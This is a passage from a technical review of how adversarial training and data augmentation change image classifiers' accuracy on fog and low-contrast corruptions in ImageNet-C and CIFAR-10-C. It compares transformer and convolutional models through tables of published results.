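| Motion blur | 54.4 | 72.3 | 82.4 | 1.14 |
| Snow | 44.9 | 68.8 | 77.6 | 1.13 |
| Impulse noise | 46.4 | 75.0 | 83.2 | 1.11 |
| Gaussian noise | 46.1 | 75.4 | 80.7 | 1.07 |
| Shot noise | 48.8 | 76.7 | 81.6 | 1.06 |
| Frost | 42.1 | 70.9 | 74.0 | 1.04 |
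| Zoom blur | 65.0 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 1.01 |
| Elastic distortion | 67.2 | 78.4 | 74.2 | 0.95 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 72.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 0.92 |
| JPEG compression | 54.2 | 76.4 | 58.7 | 0.77 |
| Pixelation | 46.8 | 75.4 | 57.4 | 0.76 |
| Mean (mCE) | 51.0 | 73.1 | 79.5 | 1.09 |

The rotation-only model misclassifies 20.8% of clean images and the robust model 26.5%, a ratio of 1.27. Fog and contrast are the only corruptions with a higher ratio, and they account for about four fifths of the rise in mCE. The mean over the other 13 corruptions barely rises, from 74.2 to 75.7.

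The robust CrossViT classifies 73.5% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but in fog, with a score above 100, it makes more errors than AlexNet.

The penalty in percentage points depends on AlexNet's error rates, which we can only estimate. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the average accuracy and mCE of several models on ImageNet-C, which together imply that AlexNet misclassifies roughly 79% of corrupted images. If that rate also holds for fog and contrast, the robust CrossViT loses about 34 points on fog and 26 on contrast. It loses 5.7 points on clean images, so the excess losses are about 29 and 20 points. These estimates are averages over five severities and are as large as the losses that Ford and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 alone.

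Adversarial training increases CrossViT's errors by a much larger factor on fog than on clean images, so the loss of accuracy on fog can't be explained just by the network being a weaker classifier overall. The first experiments couldn't rule out that explanation, because errors grew by about the same factor on fog as on clean images.

The closest comparison with a convolutional network is the ResNet-50 that Krishnamachari and colleagues trained on 25 ImageNet categories. Its errors grew by a factor of 1.56 on fog and 1.38 on contrast, both at severity 2, and by 1.18 on clean images. Dividing the first two by the third, to allow for the general decline, gives 1.32 for fog and 1.17 for contrast, the same as for CrossViT. The match must be partly luck, since the tasks, budgets and severities all differ. Still, nothing here suggests that adversarial training hurts a transformer less than a ResNet.

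### Noise and compression in the CrossViT results

Adversarial training raised CrossViT's errors on the three kinds of noise by 6 to 11%, a smaller increase than on clean images. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) describes the more familiar pattern, in which adversarially trained models do well on noise and fail on fog and contrast. CrossViT also fails on fog and contrast, but it doesn't gain on noise. This fits poorly with the frequency account, which attributes both the gain on noise and the loss on fog and contrast to the same shift towards coarse detail.

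The robust CrossViT gains a lot on pixelation and JPEG compression, though, which both damage fine detail. Tolerance of compression can hide a fog loss on the official JPEG files, as it did for Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network. Berrios and Deza's description suggests that they used the official files. If so, the CrossViT's fog score benefited in the same way, and its loss on uncompressed foggy images could be even larger.

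The network that resisted only one-step attacks did slightly worse than the robust model, with scores relative to AlexNet of 109.3 on fog and 104.9 on contrast. Chan and colleagues saw the same thing on CIFAR-10-C, where a network with almost no real robustness lost 31 points on contrast. A model can apparently lose accuracy on fog and contrast without becoming robust.

### Fine-tuning without attacks also hurt

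The released CrossViT has an error score of 37.2 on fog and 37.0 on contrast. Fine-tuning it on rotated images, with no adversarial training, raises these scores to 64.3 and 67.6. Error rises by 73% on fog and 83% on contrast, compared with 23% on clean images.

If we had compared the robust model with the released one, the obvious comparison for a downloaded checkpoint, adversarial training would have seemed to multiply fog errors by 2.9. On a log scale, the fine-tuning on rotated images accounts for roughly half of that increase, and for about 60% of the increase in contrast errors.

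Berrios and Deza do not explain this. Apart from the rotations, they describe only random cropping and mirroring for the fine-tuning runs. The released model may have had low fog and contrast errors because its original training used stronger augmentation, and five epochs without that augmentation may have partly undone the benefit. Rotation itself may also be harmful, because a model with a fixed capacity has to learn four orientations of everything. Either way, comparing a fine-tuned robust model with an off-the-shelf standard model will overstate the penalty from adversarial training. This matters especially for pretrained models, because people usually make them robust by fine-tuning.

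The comparison between the two fine-tuned models avoids most of this problem, but it covers only one pair of networks. Berrios and Deza also adversarially fine-tuned four plain ViTs with the same rotations, and the ViT-B/16's clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 67.3%. They report corruption results only for the CrossViTs, so we can't check whether the plain ViTs show the same losses. A second training run of the same pair would also help, because the contrast penalty changed so much in 2019 when the standard model changed.

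### A ViT that improved on both

One adversarially trained ViT gained accuracy on fog and contrast, but its training did not limit how much each pixel could change, so it was not Lp adversarial training. The method, from *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, uses VQGAN, an image-compression network that represents each picture as a grid of codes from a fixed set of 16,384. The attack takes one step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, which changes some of the codes (about 3.8% in the standard setting for a ResNet-50). VQGAN then turns the altered codes back into an image, and the classifier trains on it.

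The table gives the results for a ViT that already used heavy augmentation, in percent.

| Test | Standard training | Discrete adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.9 | 81.5 | +1.6 |
| Fog | 61.6 | 69.6 | +8.0 |
| Contrast | 60.2 | 71.7 | +11.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 61.9 | 71.3 | +9.4 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 57.2 | 65.2 | +8.0 |

Accuracy rose on all 15 corruptions. With a ResNet-50, the same method raised average accuracy by about two points but lowered accuracy to 41.5% on fog and 36.5% on contrast.

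The paper suggests that the method works better on transformers than on ResNets, but the two models also had different training recipes, and only the ViT's included heavy augmentation. The CrossViT result also shows that a transformer can lose a lot of accuracy when the adversary changes pixels directly.

The kind of attack probably matters more. VQGAN alters parts of the object, such as the colour of a cat's eye, while a pixel attack spreads faint noise over the whole image. The VQGAN images look more natural and contain less high-frequency change than ordinary attacked images. Training on them rewards a model less for ignoring faint differences between pixels, but it also gives much less protection against pixel attacks. The paper's strongest pixel-level test, a combination of attacks called AutoAttack, allows changes of at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. The ViT's gains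 are therefore weak evidence of how a transformer that is robust at 4/255 would perform.

### Averages for the large transformers

Liu and colleagues tested many more adversarially trained models and summarized their ImageNet-C results as 1 − mCE, written here as a percentage. AlexNet scores 0 and a perfect model would score 100, so higher is better, unlike with mCE. The adversarially trained models in the table below were all trained at 4/255, and clean accuracy is in brackets.

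| Model | Standard | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 (75.9) | – | 15.3 (66.1) |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.5 (83.2) | 56.3 (84.6) | 36.5 (76.1) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 53.2 (83.8) | 59.6 (85.8) | 38.8 (77.1) |
| ConvNeXt-L | 55.4 (84.3) | 63.7 (86.6) | 40.7 (78.1) |
| ViT-S | 32.0 (74.4) | 47.1 (81.4) | 27.8 (70.2) |
| ViT-B | 34.3 (75.8) | 57.5 (84.6) | 36.6 (73.4) |
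| XCiT-S | 50.1 (82.4) | – | 28.5 (73.3) |
| XCiT-L | 50.2 (83.0) | – | 32.0 (75.1) |
| Swin-S | 45.1 (83.2) | 50.6 (83.3) | 37.1 (75.8) |
| Swin-B | 45.6 (83.4) | 56.4 (85.1) | 39.3 (76.8) |
| Swin-L | – | 61.3 (86.3) | 43.4 (78.7) |

Adversarial training lowers the average for every model that also has a standardly trained version, except ViT-B, which gains 2.3 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacked images act as extra data augmentation for ViTs and make up for their lack of built-in structure.

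That may be right, but the gain reflects the weakness of the standard ViT-B at least as much. Trained from scratch on ImageNet, it reaches 75.8% on clean images, no better than a ResNet-50 with less than a third of its parameters. The larger ViT-L does slightly worse, at 75.2%, so the problem is not a lack of capacity, as in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' experiments. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the same ViT-B reaches 84.6% on clean images and 57.5 on the corruption average. A ViT-B that first learned to fill in masked parts of pictures, without the extra labelled images, reached 83.6% and 49.4.

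Some of the gain may also come from the augmentation in Liu and colleagues' adversarial training recipe rather than the attacks. Compared with the pretrained ViT-B, adversarial training appears to lose 20.9 points instead of gaining 2.3. Neither figure isolates the effect of adversarial training, and a fair baseline would be a ViT-B trained from scratch with the same augmentation and schedule but no attacks.

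The choice of standard model also changes how the other architectures compare. After adversarial training, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B have nearly the same average, 38.8 and 39.3. But the standard ConvNeXt-B averages 53.2 and the standard Swin-B averages 45.6, so adversarial training appears to lower ConvNeXt-B's average by more than twice as much.

Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy from adversarial training. In the ConvNeXt family, the loss rose slightly across three matched sizes, from 14.0 points to 14.4 and then 14.7, although the largest model has four times as many parameters as the smallest. In the XCiT family, the loss fell from 21.6 points to 18.2 as the models grew, but the adversarially trained and standard models in those pairs may not match in size. Larger adversarially trained models score higher than smaller ones, but so do most of the larger standard models.

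### From an average to a fog score

Suppose we knew that an adversarially trained model had improved on noise while its mCE got worse. The other corruptions would then have to get worse by more than the average. With 15 corruptions, three of them noise, let $D$ be the rise in mCE and $n$ the mean change on the noise corruptions, where a negative $n$ means fewer errors. The mean change on the other twelve is

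$$\frac{15D-3n}{12}=D+\frac{D-n}{4}.$$

Swin-B's mCE rises by 6.3 points. If its three noise scores had each improved by 10 points, the other twelve corruption scores would have worsened by 10.4 on average. This calculation doesn't show how that loss divides among blur, weather and digital corruptions. The mCE also doesn't give the individual noise scores, and we can't assume they improved, because CrossViT's didn't.

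CrossViT's mCE rose by 6.4 points, mostly because of increases of 43.6 points on fog and 32.8 on contrast. Swin-B's mCE rose by almost the same amount, 6.3 points, but the published average doesn't show whether Swin-B also lost most on fog and contrast or lost about the same on every corruption.

A better average doesn't rule out lower accuracy on fog either. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training raised average accuracy by about four points while accuracy on fog fell by 17. So ViT-B's average gain of 2.3 could include a loss on fog, even a fairly large one.

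The same problem arises with robust ResNets, which researchers have trained at many budgets. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* lists these results for ResNet-50s under the $L_\infty$ norm:

| Budget | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.7 | 76.9 |
| 1/255 | 72.1 | 78.3 |
| 2/255 | 69.1 | 80.1 |
| 4/255 | 63.9 | 85.1 |
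| 8/255 | 54.5 | 91.6 |

The results at 4/255 agree with those Liu and colleagues give for a ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues, so this is probably the same network. Small budgets barely affect mCE. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, it improves slightly, to 75.9, although clean accuracy falls by three points. Performance on some corruptions must be improving to offset that decline, and CIFAR-10-C suggests these are noise or compression. Because mCE is an average, it doesn't show whether performance on others, such as fog, is getting much worse.

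If these networks behave like the first ones, their accuracy on fog and contrast should fall as the budget grows, and the drop should be visible even at budgets where mCE has hardly changed. Per-corruption scores for this series would be an unusually good test of this, because the networks share an architecture and differ mainly in the attack used for training.

### Starting from pretrained weights

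Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improves the corruption averages of standard models by 10.8 points for Swin-B and 23.2 for ViT-B. Starting adversarial training from ImageNet-21k weights made almost no difference to robust accuracy, but the available results don't show whether it improves the corruption averages.

Singh and colleagues compared starting points for adversarial training on ImageNet. For a ViT-S, starting from a standard model already trained on the same ImageNet images, instead of from random weights, raised clean accuracy from 61.5% to 66.8% and robust accuracy from 31.8% to 39.1%. They say this is because adversarial training is hard to optimize, and starting with a good classifier gets it through the first stages. Starting from a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k brought no additional benefit.

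Liu and colleagues found similar results for Swin-B. Starting from ImageNet-21k weights left robust accuracy almost unchanged, and clean accuracy rose from 76.6% to 77.5%. They tested on 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too large to detect a small improvement. The main benefit was faster training, since the pretrained model reached competitive robustness within 100 epochs, while training from scratch took 300.

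Clean accuracy fell early in this training and then only partly recovered. Liu and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it adapts to a new task. A standard Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k scores 85.1% on the full validation set, so much of the pretrained model's advantage is lost by the end of training.

The third starting point they tried was CLIP, a model that learns from pictures paired with their captions. Starting from CLIP's image encoder, a ViT-B reached 69.0% clean accuracy and 42.8% robust accuracy, compared with 74.7% and 49.7% when trained from scratch. The gap of about seven points in robust accuracy is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. Liu and colleagues think adversarial training had to rebuild the encoder once it was separated from the part of CLIP that handles text. Other ways of making CLIP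 robust might keep more of what it had learned. For example, a method that trains the encoder to give the same output for attacked and clean images wouldn't need to replace its original representation with one for ImageNet categories.

These comparisons make it less likely that adversarial training preserves what the model learned in pretraining, as do CrossViT's large losses after ordinary fine-tuning. But none of the comparisons measured fog or contrast, and two starting points could give the same robust accuracy and different fog accuracy.

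### Can robust accuracy stand in for fog accuracy?

Most papers on robust ImageNet models report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. These results would be enough to rank the models on fog and contrast if accuracy under attack predicted accuracy on those corruptions.

*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compares how a large set of network designs, each adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, rank on different tests. On fog at severity 5, designs with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.92 (1 would mean identical rankings). Contrast was the only corruption that broke this pattern. At severity 5 its correlation was about −0.56, so the more robust designs tended to be less accurate.

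This opposite behaviour is hard to explain if fog and contrast are treated as one phenomenon. It fits the signal-size account fairly well if the more robust designs ignore small differences more thoroughly. Fog also adds cloud, which a better network may handle better. But these networks generally had very low accuracy on the strongest contrast corruption, and rankings among poor scores can reflect quirks of the designs. The networks and images are also small.

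In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found an almost perfectly linear trend across 706 models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, covering many architectures and robust training methods. The trend is strong enough to predict how a model will perform on shifted images, which differ systematically from the training data through corruption or otherwise. This helps someone choose between robust models, but it doesn't measure the fog penalty, which is the gap between a robust model and a standard one. Every robust model could follow the trend and still score 30 points below its standard counterpart in fog.

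Robust accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy even under other attacks. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S from the same earlier study had nearly equal accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack they had trained against, 35.5% and 36.6%. Under an $L_2$ attack that neither had seen, the ResNet scored 18.2% and the ViT 41.4%. Models with similar robust accuracy could therefore also differ on fog. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tested various architectures on three ImageNet-C corruptions, found that the ranking of models changed from one corruption to the next.

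### Which models have separate scores

The table sorts the adversarially trained models by what the studies report about them.

| Models | Adversarial training | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| CrossViT-18 | $L_\infty$, 2/255 | Fog and contrast separately, in Berrios and Deza |
| ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet categories | $L_2$, 3 | Fog and contrast separately, in Krishnamachari and colleagues |
| ViT and ResNet-50 | Discrete, not Lp | Fog and contrast separately, in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* |
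| ViT, Swin, XCiT, ConvNeXt and ResNet | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | Average over 15 corruptions, in Liu and colleagues |
| Swin-B from ImageNet-21k weights, ViT-B from CLIP | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | Clean and robust accuracy, in Liu and colleagues |
| ViT and ConvNeXt from standard ImageNet weights | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | Clean and robust accuracy, in Singh and colleagues |

The direct evidence on Lp-trained transformers therefore comes from CrossViT, which was trained at half the usual budget and with no pretraining beyond ImageNet. None of the studies in the table adversarially trained a model on web-scale image data or reported fog and contrast results for a robust CLIP encoder. The argument from size and data is strongest for those models, and their penalty could be anywhere from zero to as large as CrossViT's.

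Running the missing tests should take little compute compared with training the models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) released an open-source library with its benchmark that already gave access to more than 80 robust models. It is harder to find a matching standard model for each one, with the same architecture, starting weights and augmentation, and, if the robust model was fine-tuned, the same amount of fine-tuning without attacks.

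## Do large, heavily augmented models without adversarial training still do badly on fog and contrast?

Large standard models are far more accurate on fog and low contrast than a ResNet-50, but a strong loss of contrast, unlike fog, is still unusually hard for them. In *NEO*, Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of ViT on the strongest ImageNet-C corruptions. ViT-B, the middle size, classified 65.8% of foggy images correctly, compared with 29.6% for a ResNet-50, and it did better in fog than in noise. On low-contrast images it scored only 32.6%, its lowest result on any of the 15 corruptions.

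### AutoAugment in 2019

Yin and colleagues already had one standard model that did well on fog and contrast. They trained it with AutoAugment, a mixture of image operations that an automatic search selected for high clean accuracy, and hoped that more varied training images would avoid the trade-off between noise and fog. They removed the brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests those directly. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

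| Test | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, AutoAugment | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 96.9 | 76.2 | 77.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 94.6 | 57.2 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 95.3 | 44.5 | 56.6 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 78.3 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 85.6 | 42.1 | 58.3 |
| All corruptions tested | 77.3 | 86.1 | 50.9 | 58.8 |

Fog and contrast accuracy rose much more than clean accuracy, so general improvement in classification explains only part of the gain. The 13-point contrast gain on CIFAR-10-C is probably inflated, because the standard model used for comparison was unusually weak on contrast. The gain would be about 3 points against Ford and colleagues' standard model.

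On ImageNet, the network trained with AutoAugment scored 12 points higher than the standard network on contrast (56.6% against 44.5%), but 15 points higher on average across the three kinds of noise (58.3% against 43.3%). Accuracy on contrast can therefore improve while falling behind accuracy on noise.

### Do the augmentations resemble the test?

A model may do well on ImageNet-C because its training images had similar damage. Taking out AutoAugment's contrast operation doesn't fully answer this objection, since several of the remaining operations also change contrast:

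- AutoContrast stretches the pixel values until the darkest is black and the brightest is white.
- Equalize spreads the pixel values evenly over the brightness range.
- Solarize inverts every pixel brighter than some threshold.
- Posterize cuts the number of brightness levels.
- Invert turns the image into its negative.

RandAugment, which is often used to train large models, includes all of these except Invert, and it usually keeps the contrast and brightness operations too. Its contrast operation blends each image with that image's average grey, which is nearly the benchmark's own formula. A model trained this way has therefore already seen images much like the benchmark's low-contrast ones.

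Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much such resemblance matters. They represent an image operation $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it makes to the last-layer features of a standard network. The distance from a set of augmentations $A$ to a corruption is then the distance to the closest single augmentation:

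$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}\,f(c)\big\|,$$

where $c$ runs over random versions of the corruption. They use the minimum because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 different combinations of nine basic operations. On 12 of the 15 corruptions, error was lower when the augmentations were closer to the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6. AutoAugment, with its contrast operation left in, was close to the contrast corruption, as expected. On fog, however, the distance did not predict how well AutoAugment worked. By this measure, familiarity explains part of the contrast gain but not the fog gain. The measure is not always reliable, though, since it also failed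 on brightness, perhaps because the features represent overall brightness poorly.

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues left out one corruption at a time, trained a network on the others they could implement, at the same severity, and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, and accuracy on contrast from 82.3% to 90.2%. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, although the training images included low-contrast ones. AutoAugment reached 94.6% on fog without any of these corruptions. Noise in the training mixture may have lowered fog accuracy, as training on noise alone does. Even so, it seems hard to get good fog accuracy just by training on related corruptions.

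Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test whether gains from augmentation carry over to unfamiliar corruptions. Its ten corruptions were chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a standard ResNet-50. Compared with ordinary training, AutoAugment reduced error by 3.1 points on ImageNet-C but by 2.0 on ImageNet-C-bar. For the strongest combination of augmentations they tested, the reduction fell from 17.1 points to 9.4. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how closely the augmentations resemble the test corruptions, but some of it is more general.

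A small transformer in the same comparison had a lower error on the new corruptions (41.1%) than on ImageNet-C (44.5%). It appears to be DeiT-S, whose training includes RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, although Mintun and colleagues list it among models that don't rely mainly on augmentation. If it is DeiT-S, the gains from heavy augmentation aren't always limited to the benchmark.

### Fog and contrast in three sizes of ViT

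Murphy and colleagues study how to adapt a model to damaged images while it is in use, and they report its accuracy before adaptation for comparison. They use ViTs with 22, 86 and 307 million parameters, with weights from timm, a public library of image models. The paper doesn't state how these models were trained. They were probably pretrained on ImageNet-21k with the heavy augmentation of *How to train your ViT?*, since that is what their names usually refer to in timm. The table gives accuracy in percent at severity 5. The noise row is an average over three corruptions, and the blur row is an average over four.

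| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 29.6 | 46.3 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| Contrast | 9.2 | 16.0 | 32.6 | 39.7 |
| Noise | 21.6 | 32.8 | 57.1 | 62.8 |
| Blur | 14.8 | 31.9 | 45.1 | 53.3 |
| Brightness | 64.7 | 70.4 | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Average of 15 | 23.7 | 39.6 | 55.6 | 61.1 |

ViT-L classifies more than four times as many low-contrast images correctly as the ResNet-50. But its improvement on noise is even larger in percentage points, so its accuracy is 23 points lower on contrast than on noise, compared with 12 points lower for the ResNet-50. Contrast is the lowest of the 15 scores for all three ViTs.

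Fog is less of a weakness. All four models do better on fog than on blur, and all but ViT-L do better on fog than on noise. Still, a larger model isn't always better on fog. ViT-L averages 5.5 points more than ViT-B over all the corruptions but scores 3.2 points less on fog. The only other corruption on which it trails ViT-B is frost, by a negligible 0.3 points.

These results are for the highest severity, and contrast may not stand out as much at milder ones. In the AutoAugment results, which average over all five severities, contrast was nearly level with noise.

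### Much of ViT-B's contrast loss is recoverable

Murphy and colleagues' adaptation method suggests that even the strongest contrast corruption leaves enough of the picture to classify. The last layer of a ViT-B turns each image into a list of 768 numbers, from which a linear classifier picks the category. The method averages these lists over a batch of corrupted images and subtracts the average from each list before classification. It needs no labels and doesn't change the network's weights.

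With this correction, ViT-B's accuracy on low contrast rose from 32.6% to 58.2%, slightly above its corrected scores on noise. Accuracy on fog rose from 65.8% to 71.2%, while accuracy on noise rose by less than a point. Lowering the contrast had evidently shifted the internal representations of all the images in much the same direction. The classifier could not handle this shift, even though the representations still contained most of the information it needed.

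This matters for the signal-size account because, in ViT-B, much of the problem arises after the network has extracted useful features from the faint image. But the same correction raised contrast accuracy by only 3.7 points in ViT-S and 3.2 in ViT-L, so a common shift is not a general explanation.

### Models trained on up to 22 billion images

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It uses "attack" for any altered image, whether or not anyone searched for a harmful change. The six groups of attacks are random colour changes, two kinds of geometric overlay, replaced backgrounds, ImageNet-C, and artistic renditions of objects. None involves small worst-case changes to pixels.

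They score each model by its attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of correctly classified images that it gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the six groups, the rate falls with the number of training images $D$ and the number of parameters $N$. Fitting each factor separately gives a drop of 3.2 percentage points for ten times the data and 13.4 points for ten times the parameters. But larger models usually have larger training sets, so they also fitted both factors together:

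$$\mathrm{ASR}=-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}N+137.67 .$$

At a fixed model size, ten times the data now lowers the rate by less than half a point. Going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower it by about 2 points, whereas the separate fit implies more than 13. The data slope is also sensitive to how the images are counted. For example, the study lists its Swin-L as trained on ImageNet alone, but the model's clean accuracy of 86.6% suggests it is the usual version, which was pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

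We can't use these slopes to predict how models will do on fog. ImageNet-C is one of six equally weighted groups in the overall score, and the study uses 19 corruptions, so fog and contrast together make up less than 2% of that score. The study reports ImageNet-C results by severity rather than by corruption, even in the detailed appendix tables.

The table shows some of the results. For ImageNet-C, Zimmerli and colleagues estimate the failure rate as the fraction of clean accuracy that the model loses. DINOv2 is a family of models trained without labels on a curated set of images. Like CLIP, SigLIP learns from captioned images. PaliGemma is a multimodal language model, tested here with a simple classifier on top of its image features.

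| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C failures, severity 1 (%) | ImageNet-C failures, severity 5 (%) | Random contrast failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 80.0 | 16.4 | 65.4 | 2.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 million | 80.3 | 7.1 | 50.1 | 6.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 14 million | 85.7 | 8.2 | 35.5 | 2.4 |
| DINOv2-B | 142 million | 84.4 | 6.0 | 38.4 | 1.3 |
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 86.7 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
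| CLIP ViT-L/14 (DataComp) | 1.4 billion | 76.9 | 7.2 | 40.8 | 3.3 |
| SigLIP-B | 22 billion | 73.2 | 14.0 | 63.1 | 6.5 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M | 22 billion | 74.1 | 4.3 | 34.6 | 2.0 |
| PaliGemma | 22 billion | 83.7 | 11.0 | 57.5 | 3.9 |

DINOv2-G, with 1.1 billion parameters, keeps an average accuracy of about 70% on the strongest corruptions, but it could still do very badly on one of them. If it failed on every low-contrast image at severity 5, those failures would account for only 5.3 points of its 19.0% average failure rate.

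The random contrast test is more specific, but it is much too easy to settle the question. It multiplies all pixel values by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9. Only one image in six gets a factor below 0.4, the mildest contrast setting in ImageNet-C, and nearly half get a factor above 1. The multiplication also darkens or brightens the image, whereas the ImageNet-C corruption preserves the image's average brightness.

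Training details matter as well as scale. The ViT-B/16 in this study classifies about 40% of images correctly at severity 5, while Murphy and colleagues' ViT-B/16 averages 55.6%. The studies use slightly different sets of corruptions, but a gap this large between models of the same design probably comes from differences in training.

Zimmerli and colleagues also report adversarial fine-tuning, though not of the Lp kind. They fine-tuned ResNet-50s for three epochs with translucent grids of polygons laid over half of the training images, but did not search for the most harmful change. On a ten-category task with a heavy overlay, accuracy rose from 26% to 87%. The networks still did well when the overlay had new shapes or rotations, but did worse with new colours. The experiment is closer to data augmentation, and it doesn't show how adversarial training affects large models.

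### Have web-trained models already seen fog?

The overlap objection is harder to test when the training images come from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on such images. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, ImageNet-C was also much closer to LAION than their new test set was (a distance of about 40, compared with about 70).

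Zimmerli and colleagues suggest the opposite, that noise, blur and weather effects are typically absent from standard training data. They found that failures on ImageNet-C fall only moderately as training sets grow. Li and colleagues' evidence is more direct, because they looked at the images, but it doesn't imply that exposure to these effects is enough to make a model robust. SigLIP-B was trained on 22 billion web images and still fails more often at severity 5 than a ViT-B/16 trained on 14 million. The comparison is imperfect, because SigLIP-B learned from captions and the ViT from category labels. Real fog also thickens with distance, while the benchmark adds a flat layer of fog over the whole picture, so photographs of real fog only partly prepare a model for it.

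*LAION-C* has no fog or contrast corruption, but one of its six new distortions tests uneven lighting. This distortion divides the image into a 14 × 14 checkerboard and changes the brightness of the squares. With 16 categories to choose from, a ResNet-50 scored 23.4%, a ViT-B with heavy augmentation 71.4%, and a ViT-L first trained as a CLIP model 98.6%. The multimodal language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 80.1% and 84.4%, while the best human participant scored 63.4%. Both language models date from 2024, and current ones are probably better.

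Large models can evidently recognize objects under brightness changes that cause smaller models to fail. Fog differs from these changes because it varies smoothly and also fades the object. In *SwordBench*, fog did not consistently lower accuracy across different versions of CLIP, and the only corruptions tested that did were Gaussian and shot noise.

### Why high fog accuracy doesn't make adversarial training harmless

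The scores of DINOv2, SigLIP and Murphy and colleagues' ViTs measure how accurate these models are on fog and low contrast without adversarial training, but not how much of that accuracy adversarial training would remove.

The measured penalty from adversarial training can be larger when the standard model is more accurate. A standard ResNet-50 classifies 9.2% of the strongest low-contrast images correctly, so it can lose at most 9.2 points, while ViT-L, at 39.7%, could lose four times as much. A bigger penalty in the larger model might therefore partly reflect the smaller model's low starting accuracy.

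The released CrossViT model did well in fog, but its adversarially fine-tuned version did worse there than AlexNet, so starting with a good model offered little protection. The attacks used in fine-tuning accounted for about half of the decline.

Adversarial training may weaken the abilities that help a standard model in fog. Fog obscures coarse detail more than fine detail, and adversarial training nearly halved XCiT-S12's accuracy on fine detail. A large model that does well in fog because it uses fine detail could lose much of that advantage if it were adversarially trained.

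Heavy augmentation may have taught these models to adjust for low contrast before they classify an image. Adversarial training with the same augmentation might preserve this ability, which would keep the accuracy penalty small. The standard models' scores are compatible with either a small or a large penalty.

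## Can adversarial training be changed so that fog and contrast do not suffer?

Several modified forms of adversarial training lose less accuracy on fog and low contrast, and one gains accuracy on both. But in the published tests, the networks that do well on these corruptions are not the ones that withstand strong pixel attacks. Some methods clearly trade robustness to attacks for accuracy on fog. For others, nobody has reported both measurements on the same network, so the trade-off is only suspected.

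### A smaller budget

The simplest change is to weaken the adversary. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of $L_\infty$ perturbation budgets. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% for the standard network and 73.8% at the usual 8/255, but 82.7% at 1/255. Clean accuracy was 95.1% for the standard network and 93.3% at 1/255. They argue that earlier studies found little benefit on corruptions because those studies used publicly available robust networks without adjusting the budget.

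They give separate scores for fog and contrast under the $L_2$ norm at eight budgets. The robust ResNet-50s on ImageNet lack such a series. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the eight budgets, averaged over the five severities.

| $L_2$ budget | Fog | Contrast | Brightness | Gaussian noise | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 88.5 | 76.4 | 93.3 | 47.1 | 74.6 |
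| 0.01 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 93.2 | 59.6 | 78.2 |
| 0.05 | 80.8 | 65.9 | 93.0 | 76.0 | 81.9 |
| 0.1 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 92.0 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| 0.2 | 71.5 | 59.3 | 90.2 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| 0.5 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 54.1 | 44.0 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 73.7 |

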